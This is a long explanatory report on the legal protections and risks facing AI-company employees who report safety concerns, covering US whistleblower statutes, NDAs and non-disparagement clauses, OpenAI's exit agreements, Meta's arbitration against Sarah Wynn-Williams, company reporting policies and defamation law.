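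The public may learn about such a dispute only because of another lawsuit. In October 2025, while defending a lawsuit brought by xAI, OpenAI (2025) told the court that a former xAI finance employee had used an arbitration demand to allege unlawful activity at the company. The filing doesn't establish that the allegation was true, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in publicising it.

Since 2010, employers have been unable to force a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claim into arbitration under a clause signed before the dispute. Federal appeals courts have held that this exemption does not cover Dodd-Frank retaliation claims. An employee of xAI, whose parent company SpaceX is now listed, can therefore probably keep a Sarbanes-Oxley claim in open court. An OpenAI employee who reported the same deceit to the SEC would have a Dodd-Frank claim but not a Sarbanes-Oxley one, and an arbitration clause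 in her contract could send it to a private hearing. The clause could also send most state-law claims to arbitration, but it can't stop her from reporting to the SEC.

### What a winning worker recovers

A worker who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley can get her job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other harm, including her legal costs. The Act does not provide for punitive damages. Kim is seeking them under California law, along with lost pay, lost benefits, and damages for emotional distress.

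Courts normally subtract from back pay what a worker earned, or could reasonably have earned, in a new job. An AI engineer who finds similar work within a month may therefore have lost little salary, even if the company plainly retaliated. Her largest loss may be equity that had not yet vested.

Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to prevent his equity from vesting, and he sues separately for breach of the duty of good faith implied in his contract. California courts don't let employees use that duty to get around at-will employment. The state's Supreme Court has suggested that an employer might breach it by firing someone to avoid paying compensation already earned, but xAI can answer that unvested equity is by definition unearned. The retaliation claims give Kim a better way to recover the equity's value, because a court that accepted them could consider what he would have received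 if he had kept his job.

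## Can a confidentiality or non-disparagement contract stop a report?

A company usually can't use a contract to stop someone from telling a government agency about a suspected breach of law. It can often use one to stop them from telling a reporter, even if what they say is true. The law is less settled when someone tells officials about a danger that breaks no law. California's SB 53 overrides the contracts of some employees in that position, but elsewhere protection would depend mostly on a judge's view of public policy.

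### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

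OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology for the provision: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Within days, Piper published some of the paperwork. One letter required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. In two cases she examined, the documents expired after seven days.

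Business Insider describes another of the documents, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, which set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave OpenAI very wide power to take equity back. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the leak as a sign that Altman had known after all. His signature shows that he approved the power, and people can reasonably assume he read the document, but this doesn't establish that he knew how staff were using the power on people who left.

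A California employment lawyer told Vox that OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The threat may also have been legally weak, because a promise normally binds a person only if the other side gives something in return, and OpenAI was offering departing employees what they had already earned. The company could have replied that its documents let it cancel the equity, so agreeing not to cancel it was worth something, but no court had to decide the point.

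Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He has said that refusing put at risk equity worth at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly, which he could not have said if he had signed. Most people in his position could not have afforded to refuse, and the agreement barred those who signed from explaining their silence.

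OpenAI retreated within a week of the first report. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism, except in agreements where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee, and it promised to remove such clauses from its standard exit paperwork. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret, so an evaluator released from the ban could call the company reckless but could not publish her test results.

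Bullock and Arnold point out that the promise did not change the law. Any other AI company could still offer departing employees the same terms. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make contractual waivers of the rights it creates unenforceable, but Congress has not passed it.

### The SEC complaint and Rule 21F-17

OpenAI's critics then turned to the SEC. In a letter to its chair, which the Washington Post obtained in July 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had four faults:

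- The ban on disparagement made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves confidential, which hid any illegal terms.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to require it to tell staff about their right to report. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. No penalty, settlement or finding against OpenAI over the complaint appears to be public. The SEC doesn't normally announce investigations that it closes without action, so the silence could mean that the agency found nothing, chose not to pursue the matter or is still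 investigating.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. The rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline or fire them if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. It paid $130,000, although the SEC found no instance of it stopping anyone from reporting.

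The rule says "no person" may impede a report, so it covers private companies as well as listed ones. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower awards. The same fault was among those alleged against OpenAI. That month D. E. Shaw, a privately owned investment firm, paid $10 million for withholding deferred pay until departing employees stated that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. An AI company that withholds equity until a departing employee signs a ban on speaking to officials is doing something very similar.

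These precedents make the legal argument against OpenAI's old agreements fairly strong, but only the SEC can enforce the rule, since courts have not let employees sue under it. The record number of cases in the 2024 financial year is a poor guide to how often the SEC acts now, because the agency's leadership changed in January 2025. A fine on Monolith's scale would also be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

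Rule 21F-17 would prevent the company from using the evaluator's NDA to stop her from telling the SEC that the company misled investors with a false account of the tests. The rule would not help her if she reported only the danger.

Procurement rules similarly forbid companies that sell to the federal government from making staff sign confidentiality agreements that restrict them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the responsible investigators. This ban, too, applies only if the wrongdoing is connected with government business.

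### When courts refuse to enforce the contract

Outside those rules, the evaluator would argue that enforcing her NDA is against public policy. Courts decide this case by case, weighing the employer's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in the report. They also look closely at how the employee behaved.

Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, a subsidiary of General Dynamics, of cheating the US government. When she learned that her job was ending, she copied nearly 11 gigabytes of company files. The subsidiary sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and won. In 2011 a federal appeals court saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers, but held that it could not excuse copying so much without trying to select what she needed.

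Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, had more success early in his case. The bank sued him for taking documents to support his reports to regulators. In 2017 a federal judge refused to rule out his public-policy defence, so he could try to show that taking the documents had been reasonable. He still had to defend the lawsuit for years before knowing whether he would be held liable for taking them.

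California's SB 53 gives covered employees firmer protection. It bars frontier developers from making, enforcing or entering into contracts that prevent these employees from reporting a catastrophic risk through the channels the Act protects. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also applies to NDAs that employees signed before the Act took effect in January 2026. The Act separately forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures that section 1102.5 protects, such as reporting a violation to a government agency.

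The Act overrides a contract only where it also protects against retaliation, so it doesn't help a freelance red-teamer or anyone who talks to a journalist. New York's section 740 covers more kinds of danger but doesn't ban contracts that prevent people from reporting them. An evaluator there might successfully challenge her dismissal under section 740 and still have to rely on a public policy defense if the company sued her over her NDA. She could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but she would have to do so while defending against it.

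### Labour law and harassment law

Federal labour law also limits broad severance terms. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) considered a Michigan hospital that had offered severance pay to eleven permanently laid-off workers if they agreed not to disparage the hospital or reveal the agreement's terms. The Board held that offering such an agreement was illegal, even if nobody signed it, because it tended to discourage workers from exercising their rights.

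That ruling is weaker than it was. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital but declined to endorse the Board's broader reasoning. In February 2025 the NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had told regional offices to apply the ruling widely. The decision still appears to be Board precedent, but a company that uses strict severance terms now has less reason to fear prosecution.

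The National Labor Relations Act is an awkward fit for AI safety reports. It protects workers who act together over pay and working conditions, and a warning about attacks on strangers' computers is not obviously about either. It also excludes supervisors and managers, which rules out many senior researchers. The Act would mainly help indirectly. If the National Labor Relations Board ordered a company to withdraw an overly broad clause, the company could no longer use that clause to threaten safety critics either.

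Laws against secrecy about harassment are even narrower. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 makes some NDAs and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in disputes over sexual harassment and assault, but only if the parties signed them before the dispute arose. It may not cover a severance agreement signed afterwards.

Under California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, a separation agreement may not stop a former employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. Unlike most whistleblower statutes, the Act doesn't limit whom she may tell. The evaluator could argue that preparing a fraudulent safety summary is an unlawful act in the workplace. The company would answer that the legislature meant mistreatment of staff, and that the Act still lets employers protect trade secrets.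 She could reasonably argue that the Act allows her to say publicly that the company lied, but she would have a weak case for publishing the test report as proof.

### Trade secrets

A company can still bring a trade-secret claim when an NDA is void, because trade-secret law applies with or without a written contract. In 2016, Congress added an immunity from such claims in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). It protects a person from liability under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal.

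The immunity covers any individual, including freelancers and staff of outside testing firms. It covers disclosure to any government official, including a government scientist who tests AI models. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. A company that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or its legal fees from that worker under the federal statute.

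The immunity has three gaps that matter to the evaluator. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover a report of danger alone. It never covers disclosure to the press or to an independent researcher, however serious the danger. And it bars only claims under trade-secret law, so a company can still sue for breach of the NDA.

Whistleblowers have also found it hard to use the immunity to end a case early. Timothy Loftus, a manager at the insurer Unum, took boxes of company files and gave them to his lawyer, saying that he meant to report wrongdoing. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's trade-secret claim. The judge treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus had to support with evidence, and there was not yet evidence of what the files contained or whether he would use them only for a report. The judge also ordered him to surrender the files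 while the case continued.

In 2018, by contrast, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed at the outset a trade-secret claim that the drug maker Lannett had brought against a former employee. She had given company files to her lawyer, who handed them over during her discrimination lawsuit because the court required it. Lannett's own account did not allow for any other use of the files. An employee who wants the immunity to end a claim early therefore needs a record of who received each document and why.

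### Which documents could the evaluator hand over?

Suppose the evaluator works in California for a large frontier developer and still has access to her test report. The report describes a working attack, but the published summary says the model posed no serious cyber risk. This discrepancy would give her reasonable cause to suspect a breach of SB 53 and perhaps of securities law.

Her own lawyer is the safest person to tell first. The immunity covers that conversation, and the lawyer can decide what an agency needs before she sends it anything. A lawyer employed by the company doesn't serve this purpose, because he represents the company.

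| What she has | Her own lawyer | SEC or California attorney general | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her memory of the results and of how the summary misstates them | Yes | Yes | Likely breach of her NDA, even if every word is true |
| The test report, or the pages that contradict the summary | Yes, in confidence | Yes, in confidence | Likely breach of contract, and probably a trade-secret claim |
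| Prompts and code that reproduce the attack | Describe them, and hand them over only if necessary | Offer them, and agree on a secure method first | No: publication could also help attackers |
| Advice from the company's lawyers | Mention that it exists, but don't copy it | Generally no | No |
| Model weights, training methods and unrelated files | No | No | No |

She should report to the SEC only if the false summary might have misled investors. The attorney general is the better choice for a breach of SB 53. In either case, she should use only documents she was authorised to open for her job. Federal immunity expressly does not cover unauthorised access, so searching colleagues' folders could itself be an offence.

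She may not need to copy anything. An agency that knows the title, date and location of a report can demand it from the company, and an email to herself describing the report would raise fewer questions than a download. But an employee who loses her access on the day she is dismissed may never see the report again, and companies sometimes lose documents. Copying a few pages that directly prove the false statement is easier to defend than copying a whole drive or trusting the company to preserve the pages. She should take legal advice before copying anything.

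If the company had described its tests honestly, sharing the same report would be legally riskier for her. She would lose the federal immunity because she could no longer point to a suspected violation. If she reasonably feared a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would still prevent the company from enforcing its NDA over a report to the attorney general. She could then argue that she had not violated trade-secret law either, because such claims usually require breaking a duty of secrecy and state law had removed that duty. The argument is good, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

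### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

The longest-running example of what a non-disparagement clause can do involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked for Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 to 2017, eventually as director of global public policy. When the company dismissed her, she signed a severance agreement that forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about it. In April 2024 she filed a complaint with the SEC, and in March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir about the conduct of the company's executives.

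Her lawyers describe Meta's response in Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which gives her side but quotes the documents. On 6 March 2025 Meta wrote to her publishers, warning that the book might contain false statements and threatening them with defamation liability. The next day it began an emergency arbitration based entirely on the non-disparagement clause.

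Relying on the contract instead of defamation law made Meta's task much easier. In a defamation case, Meta would have had to address whether her statements were false, and American courts very rarely ban speech before a trial has settled that. Under the contract, it only had to show that she had probably criticised the company.

The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing that Wynn-Williams did not attend. Her lawyers say Meta sent notice to an email address it knew she no longer used. Gowen ruled for Meta on 12 March. He found that Meta had shown "a likelihood of success on the merits of its contractual non-disparagement claim" (KQED) and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order (Insurance Journal, 2025).

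Meta told KQED that it had acted because the allegations were "false and defamatory". The order did not rest on that claim, and the arbitrator did not need to decide whether the allegations were true. Her publisher, Macmillan, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the order "makes no reference to the claims within Careless People".

The order forbids Wynn-Williams to promote the book or make disparaging comments about Meta, and requires her to retract earlier ones as far as she can. Her lawyers say the order omits the severance agreement's exception for good-faith opinions in her later work. It doesn't bind Macmillan, which had signed no agreement with Meta, and the book became a bestseller. The allegations therefore reached the public, but the clause kept Wynn-Williams, the person best able to explain and defend them, from doing so.

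The order may also have restricted contact with officials. When the same arbitrator refused to lift it on 31 March 2025, he suggested that it did not allow informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe, because the legislators would be free to repeat her claims. She testified before a Senate subcommittee nine days later. According to her lawyers, the sanctions Meta has since sought concern public events, not her testimony. But an evaluator who read the arbitrator's remark could easily conclude that a private briefing for a senator's staff was too risky.

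Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach of the clause. In March 2026 it also asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order at a series of public events. In May, Wynn-Williams sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, because she feared anything she said would be used against her. Meta then sought further sanctions over that appearance, arguing that the publicity had raised sales.

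She sued in federal court in June 2026. Her lawyers argued that the order violated her right to free speech and that a 2022 law on sexual harassment disputes let her avoid arbitration. She also says she signed the severance agreement under duress (Fortune, 2026). Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate when she accepted a $780,000 payout (Eslinger, 2026).

Her case differs from OpenAI's exit agreements because Meta can say that it paid for her silence, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away what people had already earned. The clause was in her 2017 severance agreement. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, wrongly writes that she signed it when she joined the company, which would make it look like a routine condition of employment.

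Meta had also told shareholders in 2022 that it did not enforce non-disparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful workplace conduct, and Wynn-Williams says she relied on this when she decided to speak. In July 2024, an NLRB judge had found a less restrictive clause in other Meta separation agreements unlawful. Neither the statement nor the ruling prevented the emergency order. An employee who relies on a company's general assurance without a signed release from her own agreement takes the same risk.

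On 4 September 2026 the federal judge ruled against her and left the order in place. The judge found that she had waived her challenge by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year before she sued (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). Anyone who receives an arbitration demand over a safety disclosure should therefore object to the arbitration itself at once, in court if necessary.

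The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October 2026, and no final decision appears to be public. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* describes how Wynn-Williams had to avoid directly addressing the subject of her book when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November. The interim order, issued after one hearing in her absence, still bound her on 2 December, more than twenty months later.

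## What do AI companies' own reporting policies promise?

Among six leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic publish reporting policies written with AI safety in mind. Google and Microsoft publish general rules on reporting misconduct, Meta publishes a summary of an internal policy, and xAI publishes nothing. If the evaluator reports a danger that breaks no law, then in most states her employer's promise may be her only protection. None of the published policies appears to protect American staff who go to the press.

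The table combines information from the companies' own pages with findings from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, uses the index to grade AI companies twice a year.

| Company | What it publishes | Who may report | What they may report | Anonymous reports | Reports to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
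| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for it | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Yes | Yes, without telling the company first |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework; its general policy is internal | Staff and board members, and apparently research partners | Breaches of the safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general Code of Conduct | Employees, temps, vendors, contractors and interns | Breaches of law, the Code or company policy | Yes | Yes, for breaches of law |
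| Meta | Summary in its Code of Conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Breaches of law and of its safety framework, and other safety concerns | Promised for a new AI-risk process | Apparently yes |
| Microsoft | General standards and a reporting portal | Employees | Misconduct, and concerns about how customers use its technology | Yes | Unclear |
| xAI | Nothing | Employees only | Unclear | Unclear | It has stated that staff may report imminent threats to public safety |

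### Two routes inside OpenAI

OpenAI published its first reporting policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to publish one. The current version (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct is a breach of law or company policy, or a danger in the workplace. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so it includes dangers that break no law.

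OpenAI sends a credible report of misconduct to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Compliance and subject experts review safety concerns, a process OpenAI says is not "a formal investigation in nature". They ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may refer the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The policy sets no deadline for this review.

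What happens to the evaluator's report could therefore depend on her wording. If she wrote only that the model can carry out cyberattacks, Compliance could find that the right executives had already considered this and approved the release. If she also wrote that the published summary of her tests was false and probably breached SB 53, she would be reporting misconduct. She should name the law because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic and Meta, did not select misleading communications about AI capabilities when the Future of Life Institute asked which concerns its policy expressly covers.

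OpenAI also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It could cite those rules against someone who discusses a danger with an outside researcher in disappearing messages, as some of the three researchers it fired in the autumn reportedly did.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic's public policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks from its models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit formerly known as OAISIS or Third Opinion, analysed the policy when Anthropic first published it and stresses that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct and most breaches of law under internal rules. An Anthropic evaluator could use the policy to report that the company had skipped a test the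 framework required, but would need another channel to report that a model was dangerous even though the company had followed the framework. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a general forum for safety concerns and an emergency alert system alongside the anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the framework.

Google DeepMind publishes no reporting policy of its own. Under Google's Code of Conduct, staff can go to a manager, human resources, the Ethics & Business Integrity team or a helpline. They can also write to the audit committee of Alphabet's board about misconduct by the chief executive or other senior leaders. The ban on retaliation covers reports of a possible breach of the Code, company policy or the law, but a dangerous test result is not obviously any of these. The helpline accepts anonymous reports, but Alphabet cannot contact anonymous reporters, so they have to check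 back for questions.

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing further procedures for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will ultimately reach an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Employees with complaints about the Chief AI Officer would need to know who else could handle them. If Meta is a large frontier developer, SB 53 has required it to provide an anonymous reporting channel since January 2026. The Institute lists a matching requirement in an Illinois measure, SB 315, which also protects covered employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic dangers.

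Microsoft sends reports from its portal to a central team. Its *How to report a concern* forbids retaliation for raising a concern in good faith about potential misconduct, refusing to break the rules, or cooperating with an investigation. In November 2025, amid criticism over alleged surveillance linked to Israel's military activities, the company added a confidential form for concerns about how its technology is used. Employees can use it to report ethical, legal or human rights concerns (Sharma, *New Microsoft feature lets staff flag product misuse*). A dangerous model might count as an ethical concern, but Microsoft designed the form mainly for misuse by customers.

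xAI's explanation for keeping its policy private was that it "only applies to xAI employees", according to survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). That is a poor reason, since candidates deciding whether to join the company would want to read it too.

### When a company has to keep its promise

A promise in a company policy is enforceable on its own only if a court treats it as a contract. Courts in many states will if the promise is definite and staff could reasonably rely on it, even if nobody negotiated it. OpenAI's statement that it "strictly prohibits" retaliation is definite, but its aim of acknowledging reports within two business days is not.

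Employers usually protect themselves with a disclaimer. In *Lobosco v. New York Telephone* (2001), a dismissed employee relied on an assurance in his employer's manual that it would not punish staff who reported wrongdoing. New York's highest court rejected his claim because the manual also contained a statement that it was not a contract. California courts consider more of the circumstances, but they give great weight to a signed agreement that employment is at will. A company can also withdraw a policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could end a job-security policy with no fixed term, as long as the policy had been in force for a reasonable time and staff got reasonable notice.

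The promise may be more useful to a worker as a defence. OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority". That looks like written permission, so the company would struggle to sue someone under an NDA for making such a report. It also covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and isn't limited to reports of lawbreaking. No court appears to have ruled on this defence.

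Workers have firmer protection when a statute also covers their report. Breaking a company policy is not usually illegal. In comments on a draft California report, LawAI recommended against implying that the law should protect reports of such breaches in general. SB 53 does, however, require large developers to follow the catastrophic-risk frameworks they publish under the Act. A breach of a voluntary safety policy may also breach that framework, so an employee reporting one has reason to check.

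### How the AI Safety Index scores the policies

For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mainly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It used public documents and companies' survey answers, and gave zero where it had no information. It did not grade Microsoft.

| Company | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Oversight of the system | AI safety provisions | Overall |
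|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The score differences between the top three companies mean little. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way contact, although OpenAI's policy says the company can communicate with whistleblowers through its Integrity Line while keeping them anonymous. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. Google's score depends heavily on survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't read. Those answers earned it full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media.

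A company can also score reasonably well on its written policies and still treat critics harshly. The Institute writes that Meta's enforcement of the non-disparagement agreement Sarah Wynn-Williams signed undermines the company's policy scores. In January 2026, before Anthropic's latest revision, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had advised OpenAI's leadership on the previous version, so it was partly judging how OpenAI had responded to its advice.

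### Do staff know and trust the channels?

None of the nine companies in the index scored any points for measuring how well its reporting system works, for example by tracking how many whistleblowers suffered retaliation or were satisfied with the outcome. The companies may collect such figures privately, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether staff trust the system.

AIWI has used an anonymous survey to ask employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which reporting channels exist. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved it.

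Respondents do not have to name their employer. AIWI tries to exclude impostors through how it recruits people, questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and checks for inconsistent responses. It says it collects no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This contradiction could put off cautious employees.

AIWI plans to publish a report, but no sample size or full results appear to be public. Even a large sample might mislead, because people with a grievance may be more willing to take part. The finding that Ganz and Koch cite from an AIWI survey concerns trust in government, not in company channels. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, part of an AIWI campaign, quotes insiders who did not know of their company's channels or did not trust them. These interview quotations can't show how common the problem is.

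The campaign also cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem internally. If AI workers behave similarly, most warnings will reach a manager or an internal channel before they reach a regulator.

### The warnings to OpenAI's executives

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* gave a fuller account of two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face incident. They had emailed top executives their concerns about monitoring, but the executives put the release schedule first. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

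The New York Times had seen the messages, so the exchange is hard to dispute. Its wider claim that OpenAI repeatedly brushed concerns aside or acted too slowly relies more on unnamed employees' accounts. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster", had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI had announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. So by September, staff warnings could change a release decision, at least after a serious public incident.

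It is unclear whether the two employees also used the Integrity Line, but it might not have helped them. OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal business discussions first, which is roughly what they did. If they had then gone to Compliance, it could have found that senior executives knew about the weak monitoring and had chosen to continue. OpenAI could still have run the same tests without violating its policy.

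Outside researchers had a similar experience. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT logs. His report stalled in the official programme until he directly contacted friends at OpenAI and the company's head of security.

### Independent advice

An employee who doesn't trust her company's channel can get advice from Third Opinion, a service AIWI runs for insiders who are unsure whether a concern is serious. She sends a question through an anonymous, encrypted tool, AIWI puts it to suitable experts in confidence, and she receives their answers without having to take the matter further. If she is still worried, AIWI can refer her to organisations whose conversations with her are legally privileged, so a court normally can't force anyone to reveal them.

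The expert consultation probably has no such privilege. Telling AIWI or one of its experts about confidential test results could also breach the evaluator's contract, and SB 53, section 1102.5 and the federal trade-secret immunity don't protect disclosures to these outsiders. Encryption can hide her name, but a detailed question about an unreleased model might still identify her to anyone at the company who saw it. She could safely ask how dangerous a certain kind of cyberattack would be, but withholding details of her own results would limit what an expert could say about whether they are alarming.

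She should therefore speak to her own lawyer before sharing any details. Some nonprofits represent whistleblowers for free, but they can take only a limited number of cases. One is Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Private lawyers often work for a share of an SEC award or a court settlement. A report of fraud might lead to either, but a confidential warning about a danger that breaks no law brings in no money unless the company retaliates and she has a legal claim. She may then have to pay for advice herself. She should also get it early, since AIWI finds that most insiders seek support far too late.

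## When can a safety report lead to a defamation claim?

A safety report can lead to a defamation claim if it contains a false statement of fact that damages the reputation of a company or an identifiable person. A warning that a model is dangerous rarely leads to a claim, but an accusation that the company lied about its tests can. In most states, that accusation is also the part of the report that whistleblower law is most likely to protect.

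If a whistleblower's report turns out to be wrong, her liability for defamation depends largely on whom she told. An honest report to a California regulator is almost immune from a defamation claim, but the same statement on social media has no special protection.

### What the company would have to prove

Defamation is mainly a matter of state law, within limits that the US Constitution sets. A company that sued the evaluator would generally have to prove four things:

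- She made a false statement of fact about the company.
- She communicated it to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication. A single email is enough.
- She was at fault, meaning at least careless about whether the statement was true.
- The statement caused harm, or was so damaging on its face that the law presumes harm.

A company can't suffer emotional distress, so it can claim only for damage to its business, such as lost customers or investors. Its claim also fails if a privilege covers the statement. California defines libel, or written defamation, as a "false and unprivileged publication", which the California Supreme Court quoted in *Slaughter v. Friedman* (1982).

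A company that sues over a statement on a matter of public interest usually has to prove that the statement is false. If the company sued over the evaluator's account of the tests, her lawyers could therefore demand the test records. A company that had misdescribed its results would take a considerable risk by suing.

The evaluator's choice of words still matters. Suppose the company records a working attack in its internal report but writes in its public summary that the model poses no serious cyber risk. If she writes that the company "falsified its cyberattack test", readers may think someone tampered with the data, which nobody did. The company could also reply that the summary describes the released model, which has safeguards the tested version lacked. She would be safer writing that tests of a particular version produced a working attack, and quoting the summary.

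### Fact, opinion and "gambling with our lives"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon explained in a post on X why he was resigning from Anthropic, where he had helped train models, as he had earlier at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Fortune reported two days later that the post had more than 150 million views.

Neither company could realistically win a defamation claim over that phrase. It is a figure of speech, and no evidence could prove it true or false, because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The same applies to the charge that the companies are not acting responsibly.

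Coxon also made some factual claims. In extracts published in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. But he named none of them, and a defamation claim has to concern someone readers can identify. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune, Anthropic's head of alignment called him "correct" about the belief that AI could kill people on that scale.

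The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the two companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. If he had written that one of them falsified a named test, a court could have compared his claim with the test records.

Adding "in my opinion" to an accusation does not protect the person making it if the accusation implies a fact that can be proved false. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper columnist had suggested that a high-school wrestling coach lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The US Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinion, because the column implied that the coach had committed perjury, and a court could check whether he had. The Court still protected statements that cannot be proved false and exaggeration that no reasonable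 reader would take literally.

An opinion is safest from a defamation claim when the speaker sets out the true facts behind it. If the evaluator writes that her test produced a working attack and that releasing the model was therefore reckless, readers can judge for themselves whether they agree. If she writes only that anyone who had seen the results would know the company was dishonest, she implies that she has damning facts she isn't sharing. But her NDA probably forbids her to publish the test results, so disclosing them to reduce her defamation risk may expose her to a claim for breach of contract.

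### When the company must prove actual malice

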